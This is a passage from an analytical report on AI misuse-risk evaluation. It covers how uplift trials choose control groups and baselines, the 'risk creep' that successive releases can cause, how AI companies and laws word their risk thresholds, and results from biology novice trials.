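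The AI built into search engines makes it harder to specify which tools a control group may use. In 2024, Google introduced AI Overviews, AI-written summaries at the top of many results pages. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) found that people clicked on a source cited in an overview in only about 1% of visits, so control participants may seldom check these answers. Researchers who want a control group without AI have to block the summaries, as in the trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). If the question is what an attacker could do today without the new model, it makes more sense to leave the summaries on and report that choice.

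Help from other people is often the easiest alternative to get, since anyone who is stuck can ask a friend or post on a forum. It is reasonable for a study to forbid such help if the attacker it models would be too afraid of discovery to ask. Unplanned help can also change the comparison. Romero-Severson and colleagues ran a pilot with ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees who had no laboratory experience, and experts assisted participants who got stuck. On the first attempt, one of the five people in the control group completed the routine task, compared with three of the five in the AI group. Those who were stuck then received more guidance, and after a second attempt the totals rose to three in the control group and four in the AI group. The study was far too small to measure uplift, but it shows how practice and expert help can shrink the gap between groups.

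The researchers concluded that the task was too easy to reveal uplift reliably. They recommend making such tasks harder with tight time limits, missing supplies or mislabelled samples, so that a model has more room to help. But if the attacker would not face those obstacles, the control group will fail for reasons unrelated to the threat, and the uplift estimate will be too high.

The time limit alone can determine a study's result. If everyone with a model needs one week and everyone without it needs three, then in a one-week study everyone with the model succeeds and everyone without it fails, while in a three-week study both groups succeed. The limit should match the time the attacker would have. If nobody knows how long that is, researchers can report success at several points in time.

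Volunteers paid by the hour have less reason than a determined attacker to persist after repeated failures. If the control group gives up sooner because its work is harder, the uplift estimate will be too high. Bonuses for success would encourage persistence, but Paskov and colleagues note that they would also give the control group a reason to cheat by using AI.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns against giving the AI group training as well as AI access, because any gain could then come from either. The biology trial provided both, which is defensible if the attacker would also have learned to use the model, but the result is then the uplift from the model and training together. Giving the control group an equally long lesson in searching would help separate the two effects. The guidelines also recommend giving both groups the same interface,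 with the AI features disabled for the control group.

The interviewees wanted clearer conventions for all of this. Paskov and colleagues report three proposals:

- Researchers should state which tool or way of working the model replaces.
- Common settings, such as academic research, should have standard sets of permitted tools where feasible.
- The comparison should match the threshold or decision that the result will inform.

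Standard sets would make studies easier to compare, but they would need regular revision as ordinary software gains AI features, and a set designed for novices would not suit professionals. Matching the comparison to the decision seems the most important of the three, because even a fully documented control group is little use to a regulator whose threshold refers to a different baseline.

Paskov and colleagues also use "control" and "baseline" more narrowly than most. For them, a control is the comparison group within one study, and a baseline is the reference point for comparing results across studies or over time.

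Organizations use "uplift" even less consistently. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, RAND researchers have used it for any gain in human performance from AI access, while UK AISI uses it for the help that AI could give bad actors with harmful tasks. Anthropic applies it to CBRN risks without defining how to measure it. OpenAI rarely uses the term, and has applied it to differences in performance between model versions, with no human participants. The guidelines suggest a standard form for reporting results that would remove most of this confusion by specifying the participants, the task, the kind of AI access, the size and uncertainty of the effect, the comparison and the period.

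### How a control group can fail

Problems can also arise after a study starts. The table shows how some of the main ones affect the estimate when the model does help.

| Problem | What happens | Estimated uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination | Control participants use AI against the rules | Too low |
| Spillover | People with AI share its output or what they learned from it with the control group | Too low |
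| Rivalry | Control participants work harder to prove they can manage without AI | Too low |
| Demoralisation | Control participants resent missing out and try less | Too high |
| Unequal conditions | One group also gets better training, instructions or software | Too high if the AI group gets the extras, too low if the control group does |
| Selective dropout | Struggling control participants leave and the stronger ones remain | Too low |

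*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* covers all of these, but its example of dropout gets the direction of the bias backwards. It concludes that the effect of AI is inflated when struggling control participants leave. Their departure raises the control group's average score, which makes the AI group's advantage look smaller. On a pass-or-fail task, researchers can avoid the problem by counting everyone who leaves as a failure, provided that those people would have failed.

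Contamination is especially hard to prevent. As one of the specialists told Paskov and colleagues, people in the control group of a drug trial probably can't obtain the drug, whereas anyone with an internet connection can find a chatbot. If the true success rates are 20% without AI and 30% with it, and a quarter of the control group secretly uses AI to full effect, the control group will score 22.5% and the measured uplift will be 7.5 points instead of 10.

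Researchers who know how many people cheated can correct for it by dividing the measured difference by the difference in AI use between the groups:

7.5 points ÷ (100% − 25%) = 10 points

The estimate applies to people who would follow the rules in either group, and cheaters might gain more or less from AI than these rule-followers do.

To limit cheating, the interviewees suggested locked-down laptops, blocked websites, separate schedules for the two groups and monitoring of the control group. They also proposed an amnesty at the end of the study, when participants could admit to using AI without penalty. Some interviewees would remove anyone who broke the rules. This can introduce bias, because the people who cheat may be the ones who were failing, and removing them would leave an unusually strong control group. The guidelines instead recommend comparing everyone according to the group they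 were assigned to, and using the correction above as a check. That preserves the benefit of random assignment, but contamination still makes the main uplift estimate too low, which is more dangerous than too high when a developer is deciding whether a model is safe to release.

Rivalry and demoralisation arise because participants know whether they have AI. Drug trials can use a placebo to keep participants from knowing which group they are in, but there is no convincing placebo for a chatbot. The two reactions bias the estimate in opposite directions, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel. Researchers can use logs of how long people work to check whether one group is trying harder. The guidelines suggest offering the control group AI access after the study for fairness, which might also reduce resentment.

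Some people now refuse to join a control group. METR paid 57 experienced open-source developers to work on more than 800 of their own tasks, and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. An earlier METR experiment had found that AI made tasks take 19% longer. In the new one, returning developers finished tasks 18% faster with AI and new recruits 4% faster, but neither result ruled out the possibility that AI slowed them down.

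METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. More developers than before declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the study for the same reason, and one developer completed none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. The experiment therefore lost many of the people and tasks with the most to gain from AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which it thinks contributed to the refusals.

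Its possible remedies include shorter experiments, higher pay and fixed tasks. Misuse studies usually fix the tasks already, so participants can't withhold the ones they most want to use AI for. They can still decline to take part, and fixed tasks prevent the switching that some of METR's developers described.

### When nobody can run a trial

Researchers can't run a trial of a real attack, and for very rare events even a safe imitation would need an impossibly large number of participants. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, from the organisation SaferAI, sets out a six-step alternative:

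1. Choose scenarios, each combining a type of attacker, target and attack.
2. Break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success at each step, and the damage from a successful attack.
3. Estimate these figures for attackers who make little or no use of AI.
4. Choose evidence of what an AI model can do, usually its scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks.
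5. Ask experts how a model with those abilities would change the figures.
6. Combine the estimates in a computer simulation.

Expected harm in a year is the number of attackers multiplied by the attempts per attacker, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the average damage. The marginal risk is the difference between expected harm with and without the model.

Analysts draft the no-AI estimates from the historical record and revise them after at least one specialist has reviewed the whole scenario. To test whether reviewers scrutinize the estimates, the SaferAI team gave one cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities, after secretly falsifying three of them and the reasons given for them. The expert objected to all three. This shows that a specialist can notice badly wrong figures, but not that the other nine were right.

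The next round of expert judgement is more formal. Experts receive the historical evidence and consider about five levels of AI ability, each defined by the hardest benchmark task a model can reliably solve. For each level, they give their best guess at a parameter, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range. They make these estimates alone, discuss them as a group and then revise them. One risk model can take an expert up to a month of part-time work. To save effort, the cyber analysts don't estimate uplift for any step that attackers already pass more than 85% of the time without AI, because there is little room for improvement.

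The simulation preserves the experts' uncertainty instead of reducing their answers to an average. For each parameter, analysts fit a curve to each expert's answers that shows how likely the expert considers each value. The simulation then picks an expert at random, draws a value for every parameter from that expert's curves and calculates the resulting harm. It repeats this many times, and the spread of the results shows how uncertain the estimate of total harm is.

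An invented case shows why the experts' views on the baseline matter so much. A hundred attackers each make two attempts a year, and each attempt has three steps. Two experts agree that attackers pass the first and last steps half the time, and that the model would let them pass the middle step 80% of the time. They disagree only about how often attackers pass the middle step without the model.

| | Expert A | Expert B |
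|---|---|---|
| Chance of passing the middle step without the model | 20% | 60% |
| Successful attacks a year without the model | 10 | 30 |
| Successful attacks a year with the model | 40 | 40 |
| Attacks added by the model | 30 | 10 |

The experts agree about what the model can do, yet one estimate of its uplift is three times the other. Averaging their baselines first would give 20 added attacks and hide their disagreement. Drawing all the values from one expert at a time keeps both views in the result.

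The method still depends on which routes the analysts include. For simplicity, the simulation gives no weight to routes to success outside the scenario, which a control group with a fixed method also leaves out. The chosen scenarios also favour attacks that were common in the past. Other simplifications probably make the estimated risk too low. The model does not account for easier attacks attracting more attackers, and the experts' ranges describe uncertainty about average outcomes, so they understate the contribution of rare disasters.

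Checking the totals against real events is difficult because AI models and attackers' behaviour are both changing. SaferAI has so far applied the method in depth only to cyber attacks, and hopes to test it there by registering predictions in advance for uplift experiments.

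## Comparing with a world before AI or with the AI already available

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* uses a baseline of attackers who make little or no use of AI, although anyone planning an attack in 2026 can choose from many models. The alternative is to assume that attackers already have today's chatbots and estimate what one more model would add. Both comparisons are legitimate, but they can produce very different results for the same model.

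*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a 2025 workshop paper by Jide Alaga and Michael Chen, defines the pre-AI baseline as a world without modern AI systems, such as one with only the technology of 2023. The post-AI baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available, so a single poorly safeguarded release can raise it for every developer.

A comparison with the pre-AI baseline measures the total rise in risk, including the part due to earlier models, so it doesn't isolate the latest model's contribution. A comparison with the post-AI baseline does isolate it, but leaves out the earlier rise. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* accepts that comparing a new language model with existing ones, instead of with the web, can be valuable for assessing a particular release, but objects to making release policy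 depend on that comparison.

In 2024, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* noted that it was unclear whether the baseline should include current AI systems and, if so, whether to count a company's own models or only those of its competitors. It also considered a baseline that includes models competitors are expected to release. With that baseline, each company could behave recklessly partly because it expected the others to.

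### Five releases under a three-point limit

In this invented example, 20% of attempts at a harmful task succeed without AI. Five models then come out one after another, and each adds two percentage points to the success rate. A rule allows a release if it adds no more than three points.

| Release | Success rate | Rise over the previous release | Rise over the pre-AI baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
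| None (pre-AI) | 20% | – | – |
| First | 22% | 2 points | 2 points |
| Second | 24% | 2 points | 4 points |
| Third | 26% | 2 points | 6 points |
| Fourth | 28% | 2 points | 8 points |
| Fifth | 30% | 2 points | 10 points |

If the rule uses the post-AI baseline, all five models pass, and together they raise the success rate by ten points. If it uses the pre-AI baseline, the first model passes and the second fails.

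The pre-AI rate stays at 20%, so a limit of three points above it caps the success rate at 23%, however many models appear. The fixed baseline therefore turns a limit on marginal risk into a limit on absolute risk, at least while the number of attempts stays the same. The post-AI rule limits only the increase from each release, so it would permit a rise of up to 15 points over five releases. OpenAI wrote in its 2025 Preparedness Framework that it could deploy better models more often than ever. Under a rule like this, more frequent releases would let risk rise faster. A developer whose new model was ten points better than anything available could also satisfy the rule by releasing a few intermediate versions first.

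The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, calls this kind of escalation "risk creep" in its 2025 report *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks*. Ziosi et al. and Williams et al. both compare it to a frog in slowly heating water. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* warns that the growth could be exponential. The growth in the example is linear because the limit is a fixed number of points, but if the limit were a percentage of the existing risk, the increases would compound. If such a limit allowed each release to add 10% to expected harm, and each did, five releases would multiply the harm by 1.6 and twenty-five by almost eleven.

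Small increases are also harder to detect than their total. A developer that tested each model only against the previous one could find "no significant uplift" five times in a row, while a far smaller study could detect the whole ten-point rise.

Some of the rise may not appear in any release's figures, because people learn to use a model better after it comes out and build software around it. If its weights are open, they can also retrain it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* makes this point about DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight reasoning model, and argues that a comparison at the time of release cannot determine how much harm will follow. It proposes deciding in advance what will trigger another measurement of the change.

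Suppose the first model in the example raises the success rate from 20% to 22% on release, and its users raise it to 25% over the next year. A second model then raises it to 27%. Its developer compares this with the 25% that people could already achieve and reports an increase of two points, as the first developer did. The reported increases add up to four points, although the success rate has risen by seven. Neither developer has misreported anything, but both reports omit the three points that users gained after the first model's release. A comparison with the original 20% would include them.

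The post-AI baseline can fall if a developer withdraws a closed model or strengthens its safeguards, because attackers then lose some of what they had. Open-weight models make a fall less likely because nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded. A dangerous open-weight release would therefore raise the baseline more or less permanently, and later models could be equally dangerous without adding any marginal risk. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* calls it a slippery slope to judge a developer's new open-weight release by how much risk it adds compared with the previous one.

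### What a fixed baseline costs

A fixed baseline prevents creep only if researchers can still measure it, which gets harder every year. OpenAI defines its biology threshold relative to a baseline of unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. To reproduce that baseline, researchers would have to give the control group a search engine without AI summaries and without the papers, tutorials and software published since 2021. They would also need volunteers who had learned nothing from a chatbot in the meantime. Blocking the AI summaries is feasible, but it produces a 2026 baseline without AI rather than a 2021 baseline.

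The gap between those two baselines contains everything else that has changed. The Frontier Model Forum objects to fixed baselines partly for this reason, since threats also evolve in ways that have nothing to do with AI. To continue the invented example, suppose that comparable people in 2021 would have succeeded 15% of the time, and that better published guides and cheaper equipment have since raised this to 20% for people who don't use AI. The fifth model's success rate of 30% is then 15 points above the 2021 level:

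15 points = 5 from changes unrelated to AI + 8 from the first four models + 2 from the fifth

An experiment run today with a no-AI control group would find an uplift of ten points. A comparison with results recorded in 2021 would find fifteen, but five of those would come from ordinary progress rather than AI. Ordinary progress can also make an attack harder. Software companies have repaired many of the flaws that attackers exploited in 2021, so that year's tools would probably do worse against a current network than they did then. A dated baseline for cyber attacks would therefore have to specify the defences as well as the tools.

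Naming a baseline year also leaves unclear whether early AI models count. Alaga and Chen use 2023 as an example of a world without modern AI. Williams and colleagues, citing the same paper, describe a comparison with the models available in 2023, when ChatGPT was already popular and OpenAI released GPT-4. Even in 2021, developers could already use GPT-3. Anyone who sets a baseline by date should therefore state whether the control group gets the AI available at that date.

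If researchers can no longer recreate the starting point, they can add up the measured steps between successive models. The uncertainty adds up too. If five independent studies each have a margin of error of four points, their total has a margin of about nine:

4 × √5 ≈ 9

If each step showed a two-point rise, the sum would be ten points, plus or minus nine, whereas a single direct comparison of the same size would give ten, plus or minus four. The sum would also miss any growth between a model's release and its successor's test. A better precaution is to repeat the no-AI condition regularly, with the same tasks and similar participants, while people are still willing to work without AI. METR's trouble recruiting software developers suggests that this will become more expensive.

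A fixed baseline also gives little information about a particular release once models have passed the threshold. OpenAI has treated models as High in biology since *ChatGPT agent*. Any later model that helps novices at least as much will also be High relative to 2021, whether it is a minor update or a large advance. The threshold still determines which safeguards a developer needs. To tell whether the newest model requires stronger safeguards, the developer needs a higher threshold or a comparison with the previous model.

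The Forum's other objection is that a developer that kept to a fixed standard could fall behind competitors with weaker safeguards. It doubts that companies could sustain such a standard without industry-wide or international rules. The companies that would have to comply fund and run the Forum, but the argument doesn't depend on their interests. In the example, if a 23% ceiling bound only one developer, its model would stay off the market while the others' models still raised the success rate to 30%. Evaluators can always measure the total rise from a fixed baseline, but the baseline can limit that rise only if it applies to every developer whose models attackers could use.

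### How six companies word their thresholds

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies that had published policies for evaluating their models for severe risks. Alaga and Chen reviewed such policies and found that developers specified their baselines inconsistently. The table shows how much the wording differs among the Forum's six member companies. OpenAI's phrase was still in force in 2026, and the other phrases come from policy versions current in 2025, as the Forum and Williams and colleagues report them.

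| Company | What the model is compared with | Does the baseline include other AI models? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (biology and chemistry) | "baseline of tools available in 2021" | No modern ones |
| Anthropic | A fixed 2023 baseline, for risk before safeguards | Depends on whether the models of 2023 count |
| Google DeepMind (security of model weights) | "other publicly available models that have weaker security applied" | Yes |
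| Meta | Whether a threat scenario "would not occur without this particular model" | Yes |
| Microsoft | "currently available tools and information, including currently available open-weights models" | Yes, at least open-weight ones |
| Amazon | "other publicly available research or existing tools, such as internet search" | Unclear |

These phrases give different answers for the fifth model in the invented example. The model adds at least ten points relative to a world without AI, but two relative to the fourth model. Under Microsoft's wording, the answer is two points if the fourth model has open weights. It is less certain if the fourth model is a closed commercial product, which may or may not count as a "currently available" tool. Either answer is defensible under Amazon's wording.

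Meta's test is the hardest to meet. Its framework sets thresholds by whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, and a model is critical only if the scenario would not occur without it. Suppose two developers release equally capable models on the same day, and either would be enough for an attack to succeed. Neither model is critical, because withholding only one would not prevent the attack, although withholding both would. If the releases were a month apart, only the first would be critical. Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta applies the test in practice.

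OpenAI and Meta both look for "net new" outcomes, and OpenAI credits Meta's framework with helping to inspire its criteria, but they use the phrase in nearly opposite ways. According to the Forum, Meta counts an outcome as net new if people could not previously achieve it with existing tools, *including* other frontier models. OpenAI counts an outcome as net new if people could not achieve it *without* frontier AI, using existing tools ("e.g., available as of 2021"). OpenAI uses this criterion to decide which kinds of risk to track, before it tests any particular model. It also counts an outcome as new if AI makes it possible at a larger scale, for a different kind of attacker or at a lower cost, so a much cheaper version of an old attack could qualify if the harm was severe enough.

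OpenAI's thresholds don't all specify a baseline date. The threshold for AI that speeds up AI research compares the company's researchers with their 2024 baseline. In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it removes "existing bottlenecks" to carrying out attacks on a larger scale, with no date given. Read literally, "existing" could imply a post-AI baseline, because once one public model has removed a bottleneck, a second model with the same ability would not count as removing it. OpenAI may not intend that reading, and specifying a date would rule it out.

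The most serious tier, Critical, is mostly free of these problems because it covers threats with no ready precedent. If nobody could do something before AI, the pre-AI baseline is zero and marginal risk equals absolute risk. OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity describes what a model can do against well-defended systems without human help, and makes no comparison with other tools. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports preliminary evidence that OpenAI's forthcoming Astra model might meet that threshold. OpenAI tightened security and monitoring as a result, without first having to establish what a rival's model could do.

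OpenAI's governance framework, published in May 2026, describes the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of the company's approach (OpenAI, 2026). The newer framework keeps the 2021 baseline, but its example is information that a non-specialist would struggle to find through the "open internet or manuals". This makes the baseline ambiguous, because the open internet of 2026 contains a good deal that was not there in 2021. The example also likens the model's help to talking directly with experts, which would be a third standard if an evaluator used it as a control condition. In August, OpenAI announced that it would revise the Preparedness Framework, so the baseline date may change.

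Google has also revised its wording. In June 2025 the Forum quoted a Google provision for adjusting security levels if a model was no more capable than widely available ones "that have not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks". By September, as Williams and colleagues quote it, the comparison was with public models under weaker security. The later wording no longer includes the condition that kept models with a record of severe harm out of the baseline. An evaluator who cites a company's threshold should therefore give its version as well as its name.

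Some frameworks use both kinds of baseline at different stages. The Forum describes two decisions: whether a model is capable enough to need extra safeguards, and whether the risk that remains after adding them is acceptable. For the first decision, Anthropic used its 2023 baseline, and OpenAI uses a 2021 baseline in biology. For the second, both companies had provisions for reconsidering safeguards if a competitor released a comparable model without such safeguards. A company can therefore accurately call its baseline fixed even though its final safeguards depend partly on what others have released.

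Alaga and Chen recommend that developers state whether they use a pre-AI or a post-AI baseline, disclose more about the factors behind the risk, and prepare to reduce total risk by the time it becomes unacceptably high. Stating the baseline would take almost no effort and would clarify what Amazon's "existing tools" include. Preparing to reduce total risk is much more demanding, because someone would have to keep measuring from a fixed starting point, decide in advance what total is unacceptable, and have a way to reduce it. One developer can restrict its own models, but it can't control its competitors' models or weights that are already public.

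### Baselines in law and official guidance

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which helps developers comply with the AI Act, includes a test of whether a model is "similarly safe or safer" than an existing one. Under its governance framework, OpenAI decides every six months whether to update the safety report on its most capable models, and considers an update unnecessary if the model passes this test. Developers can then avoid repeating a full assessment for every minor version. But "similarly" allows a slightly riskier model, and if each new version could serve as the reference for the next, the small increases in risk would add up, as in the five-release example. Comparing every version with one fully assessed model would prevent that.

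The code treats security, meaning protection against theft of a model's weights, separately from safety measures such as refusals. According to Williams and colleagues, its security commitment appears to allow comparisons with open models. This makes some sense, because a thief gains little by stealing a model no better than one anyone can download. Williams and colleagues found it less clear whether the code or the AI Act allows the same comparison for safety measures.

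California's SB 53 sets a baseline in its definition of catastrophic risk, which excludes risks from information that a model provides if the public can already get it, in substantially similar form, from a source other than a foundation model (a large general-purpose AI model). This baseline doesn't exactly match either of Alaga and Chen's. It has no fixed date, so it expands as people publish more, but it leaves out foundation models. A developer cannot claim the exclusion merely because a competitor's chatbot gives the same answer, but may be able to if the answer is in a textbook or on a website. If a model wrote the website's text, the law's wording leaves room to argue about whether the source is the website or the model.

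The exclusion also covers only information. A model that works through a user's particular mistakes, or carries out steps as an agent, provides something that a page of public text does not. A model that gathers scattered facts into usable instructions is a harder case, because the combination may not be public even if each fact is. Whether the exclusion applies could then depend on how "substantially similar form" is interpreted.

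The governance framework that OpenAI wrote to comply with the law covers risks that a model will "materially contribute" to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage in a single incident. Its test for whether a model caused the harm is looser than Meta's. If either of two models would have been enough for an attack, the one the attackers used could still have contributed materially, even though the attack would have happened without it.

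## Biology studies: novices with the internet against novices with AI

Most uplift experiments in biology compare people who have AI and the internet with people who have only the internet. Two of them, both published in 2026 using AI models from mid-2025, seem to contradict each other. In one, done in a laboratory, few novices completed a demanding set of tasks, with or without AI. In the other, done at a computer, novices with AI were more than three times as accurate as those without it. The two control groups had nearly the same resources, so the difference must come mainly from the tasks, how researchers scored them and how much the internet alone could teach.

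### From demonstrations to controlled trials

Early work had no control group. For example, "Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?" (Soice et al., 2023) showed what information chatbots provide about biology with both beneficial and harmful uses, but not how much of it a search engine would have provided.

RAND and OpenAI each published a study in 2024 with an internet-only control group. Participants made plans and looked up information but did no laboratory work. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that controlled studies found limited evidence that general-purpose models added much to what people could already do with the internet.

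Anthropic's own 2025 trials gave more cause for concern. They tested whether Claude models helped novices with the acquisition stage of a biological weapons scenario, and produced uplift ratios of 2.53 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for Claude Sonnet 4. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, call the uplift notable and report that it contributed to Anthropic's decision to apply stricter protections to Opus 4. They add that earlier uplift studies had as few as eight to ten participants.

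Anthropic has since added other comparisons to its system cards, the documents it publishes with each model. *Section 2*, an online summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives mean scores in a virology trial that range from 0.27 for the control group to 0.68 for people using the model as an agent. People using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical errors, compared with 6.6 for those using the older Claude Opus 4.6. Including both a control group and an older model lets readers see the total gain from AI and how much of it the new model adds.

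The September 2026 system cards relied heavily on expert ratings and comparisons with earlier models. For Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic asked specialists to rate the model's help from 0 to 4, where 0 meant nothing useful beyond textbooks or a simple web search and 4 meant insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. The scale therefore measures progress from an internet baseline towards human expertise. The biology experts gave a median score of 2, meaning that the help saves an expert meaningful time. Those who had also tested Claude Mythos 5 rated the new model the same or lower. Later that month, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that the model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1.

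Trials with novices now have less influence on Anthropic's decisions, because the company already treats these models as able to help people with basic technical training make known weapons. According to its card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic may skip uplift trials for models that do not advance the frontier, since the results would be unlikely to change its risk assessment. Skipping trials saves effort but leaves fewer measurements of how much novices gain. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* urged Anthropic to expand its evaluations with human participants and to conduct independent risk assessments.

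Anthropic also describes uplift against a much more demanding baseline. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains significant uplift as capabilities that a malicious actor "could not find anywhere else". Taken literally, "anywhere else" includes every other AI model, as well as books, websites and people.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* tested what novices could do in practice. Active Site, a research nonprofit, recruited 153 people in the Boston area who had no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates. Between June and August 2025 they had 39 four-hour sessions, or 156 hours in all.

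Researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI alongside the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone took the same four-hour course on using language models before the assignment, although the paper describes the AI group's condition as access plus training. Any difference between the groups should therefore come from access to the models.

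The participants worked alone on five tasks. Three of these made up the core sequence: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Participants received goals but no instructions, and could try each task as often as they liked. The scientists who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The risk ratio (the first rate divided by the second) was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplying it by about 2.6.

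The AI group did better on four of the five tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without it, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 80% and 63%. This difference was significant but deserves some caution, because the researchers tested several tasks without adjusting for the greater chance of a false positive. People with AI also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner.

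The researchers then divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps. The AI group had a higher completion rate on every step except the final step of assembling DNA. These 21 results aren't independent, since anyone who reaches a late step has usually passed the earlier ones. Still, they suggest that AI helped people get started and make progress, even though it didn't help more of them finish.

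To use more of the data, the researchers fitted a statistical model that combined all five tasks. It estimated that AI multiplies success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that AI helps. (The main result has the same upper limit by coincidence.) For the core sequence alone, the estimate was 1.32, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35. The researchers had not planned this analysis, and it assumes that AI's effect on one task gives some information about its effect on the others. It is reasonable evidence of a modest benefit, but weaker than a planned result.

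### What nine successes can rule out

So few people completed the core sequence that the main result cannot show that uplift is zero. The planners had expected 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete it. At those rates, about 75 people per group would have given them a 90% chance of detecting the difference.

| Core task | Internet, expected | Internet, actual | AI, expected | AI, actual |
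|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing cells | 53% | 55% | 58% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA | 58.5% | 18% | 85.5% | 16% |
| Producing a harmless virus | 42% | 12% | 63% | 18% |
| All three | 18.8% | 6.6% | 40.4% | 5.2% |

The control group grew cells about as successfully as the planning figures assumed, although the paper's discussion describes the group's success as much higher than anticipated. The other two tasks were far harder for both groups.

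The planners' figures imply a ratio of about 2.15, which lies inside the trial's interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the trial did not rule out the relative effect it was designed to detect. It did rule out the absolute effect the planners had expected, a gain of 21.6 percentage points with AI. The same nine successes give a 95% interval for the difference between the groups that runs from roughly 10 points worse with AI to 7 points better.

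The absolute result is reassuring, but it depends on how hard the tasks were under these conditions. If more time or practice had let 30% of the control group succeed, doubling that rate with AI would have added 30 percentage points. In the actual trial, doubling the control group's rate would have added fewer than seven.

The trial could easily have missed smaller gains. If AI had raised the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it. Detecting a doubling of the 6.6% rate under the usual statistical standards would take about 320 people per group.

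Active Site explains that one or two lucky participants could swing the result. Differences in ability also matter. If success at assembling DNA had been unrelated to success at producing the virus, about 2% of the control group would have completed the whole sequence. Three times that many did, so the same few people tended to succeed at everything. If one of the control group's five finishers had been randomly assigned to the AI group instead and had still finished, the AI group would have come out ahead.

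Forecasters had also expected more from AI. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people before the results were known: 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists.

| Median forecast | Internet only | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.25 |
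| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 |

The virologists' forecasts were furthest from the actual success rates, but the ratio of their medians was close to the pooled estimate of 1.32. The superforecasters came much closer on the rates and expected AI to double them. The virologists' match may be luck, since there were only 17 of them, but it shows that someone can misjudge how capable novices are without being far wrong about how much AI helps them.

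Forecasters in the survey also estimated the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028, accidental or deliberate, that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. Their median was 0.3%. It fell to 0.2% once they knew the trial's results, although 30 of the 65 people who answered the second survey did not change their forecast. When they imagined a later trial in which 25% of participants succeeded with AI and 5% without it, the median rose to 0.7%. They therefore expected a fivefold gain in laboratory success to roughly double the risk of an outbreak, presumably because an outbreak depends on more than laboratory skill.

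### What the control group could use

The control group could use search engines, videos, textbooks and scientific papers, but the researchers blocked every AI tool they knew of, including the summaries in search results. The result is probably too high as an estimate of what a new model would add for someone in 2026, whose ordinary searches already include some AI help. Four control participants admitted to occasionally using AI for study, which would lower the estimate slightly, but excluding them did not change any conclusion.

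Neither group could ask another person for help. Participants could read forums but not post on them, and the researchers blocked email and messaging. If an attacker could ask for advice, this rule may have made the uplift estimate too high, since people without AI had more unanswered questions and so more to gain from an adviser. It could also have made the estimate too low, since someone with AI might need only a brief correction from an expert to succeed.

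Active Site also supplied a fully equipped laboratory. Participants had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, but did not have to obtain them. If only one attacker in ten could obtain what they needed, with or without AI, including that step would cut both groups' success rates to a tenth. The difference between the groups would also shrink to a tenth, but the ratio would stay the same. If AI doubled the chance of obtaining what they needed, the ratio would double too. Supplying the materials therefore overstates the absolute uplift if AI doesn't help attackers obtain them, and understates the ratio if it does.

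The developers' safety classifiers, which block dangerous requests, were switched off for the trial. This suits a worst-case test but could overstate the uplift from the public versions of the same models. The estimate could also be too low, because participants could not study outside the sessions and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph can help a model diagnose a problem. However, people who used AI more did not grow cells more successfully, so heavier use alone might not have raised the estimate.

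The internet was also a stronger alternative than the term "search engine" implies. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Much of what novices lacked was practical technique, which a video can show.

Participants' opinions would have been a poor substitute for the control group. Between the second week and the last, participants without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while participants with AI became less convinced that it had helped.

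### The same baseline at a computer

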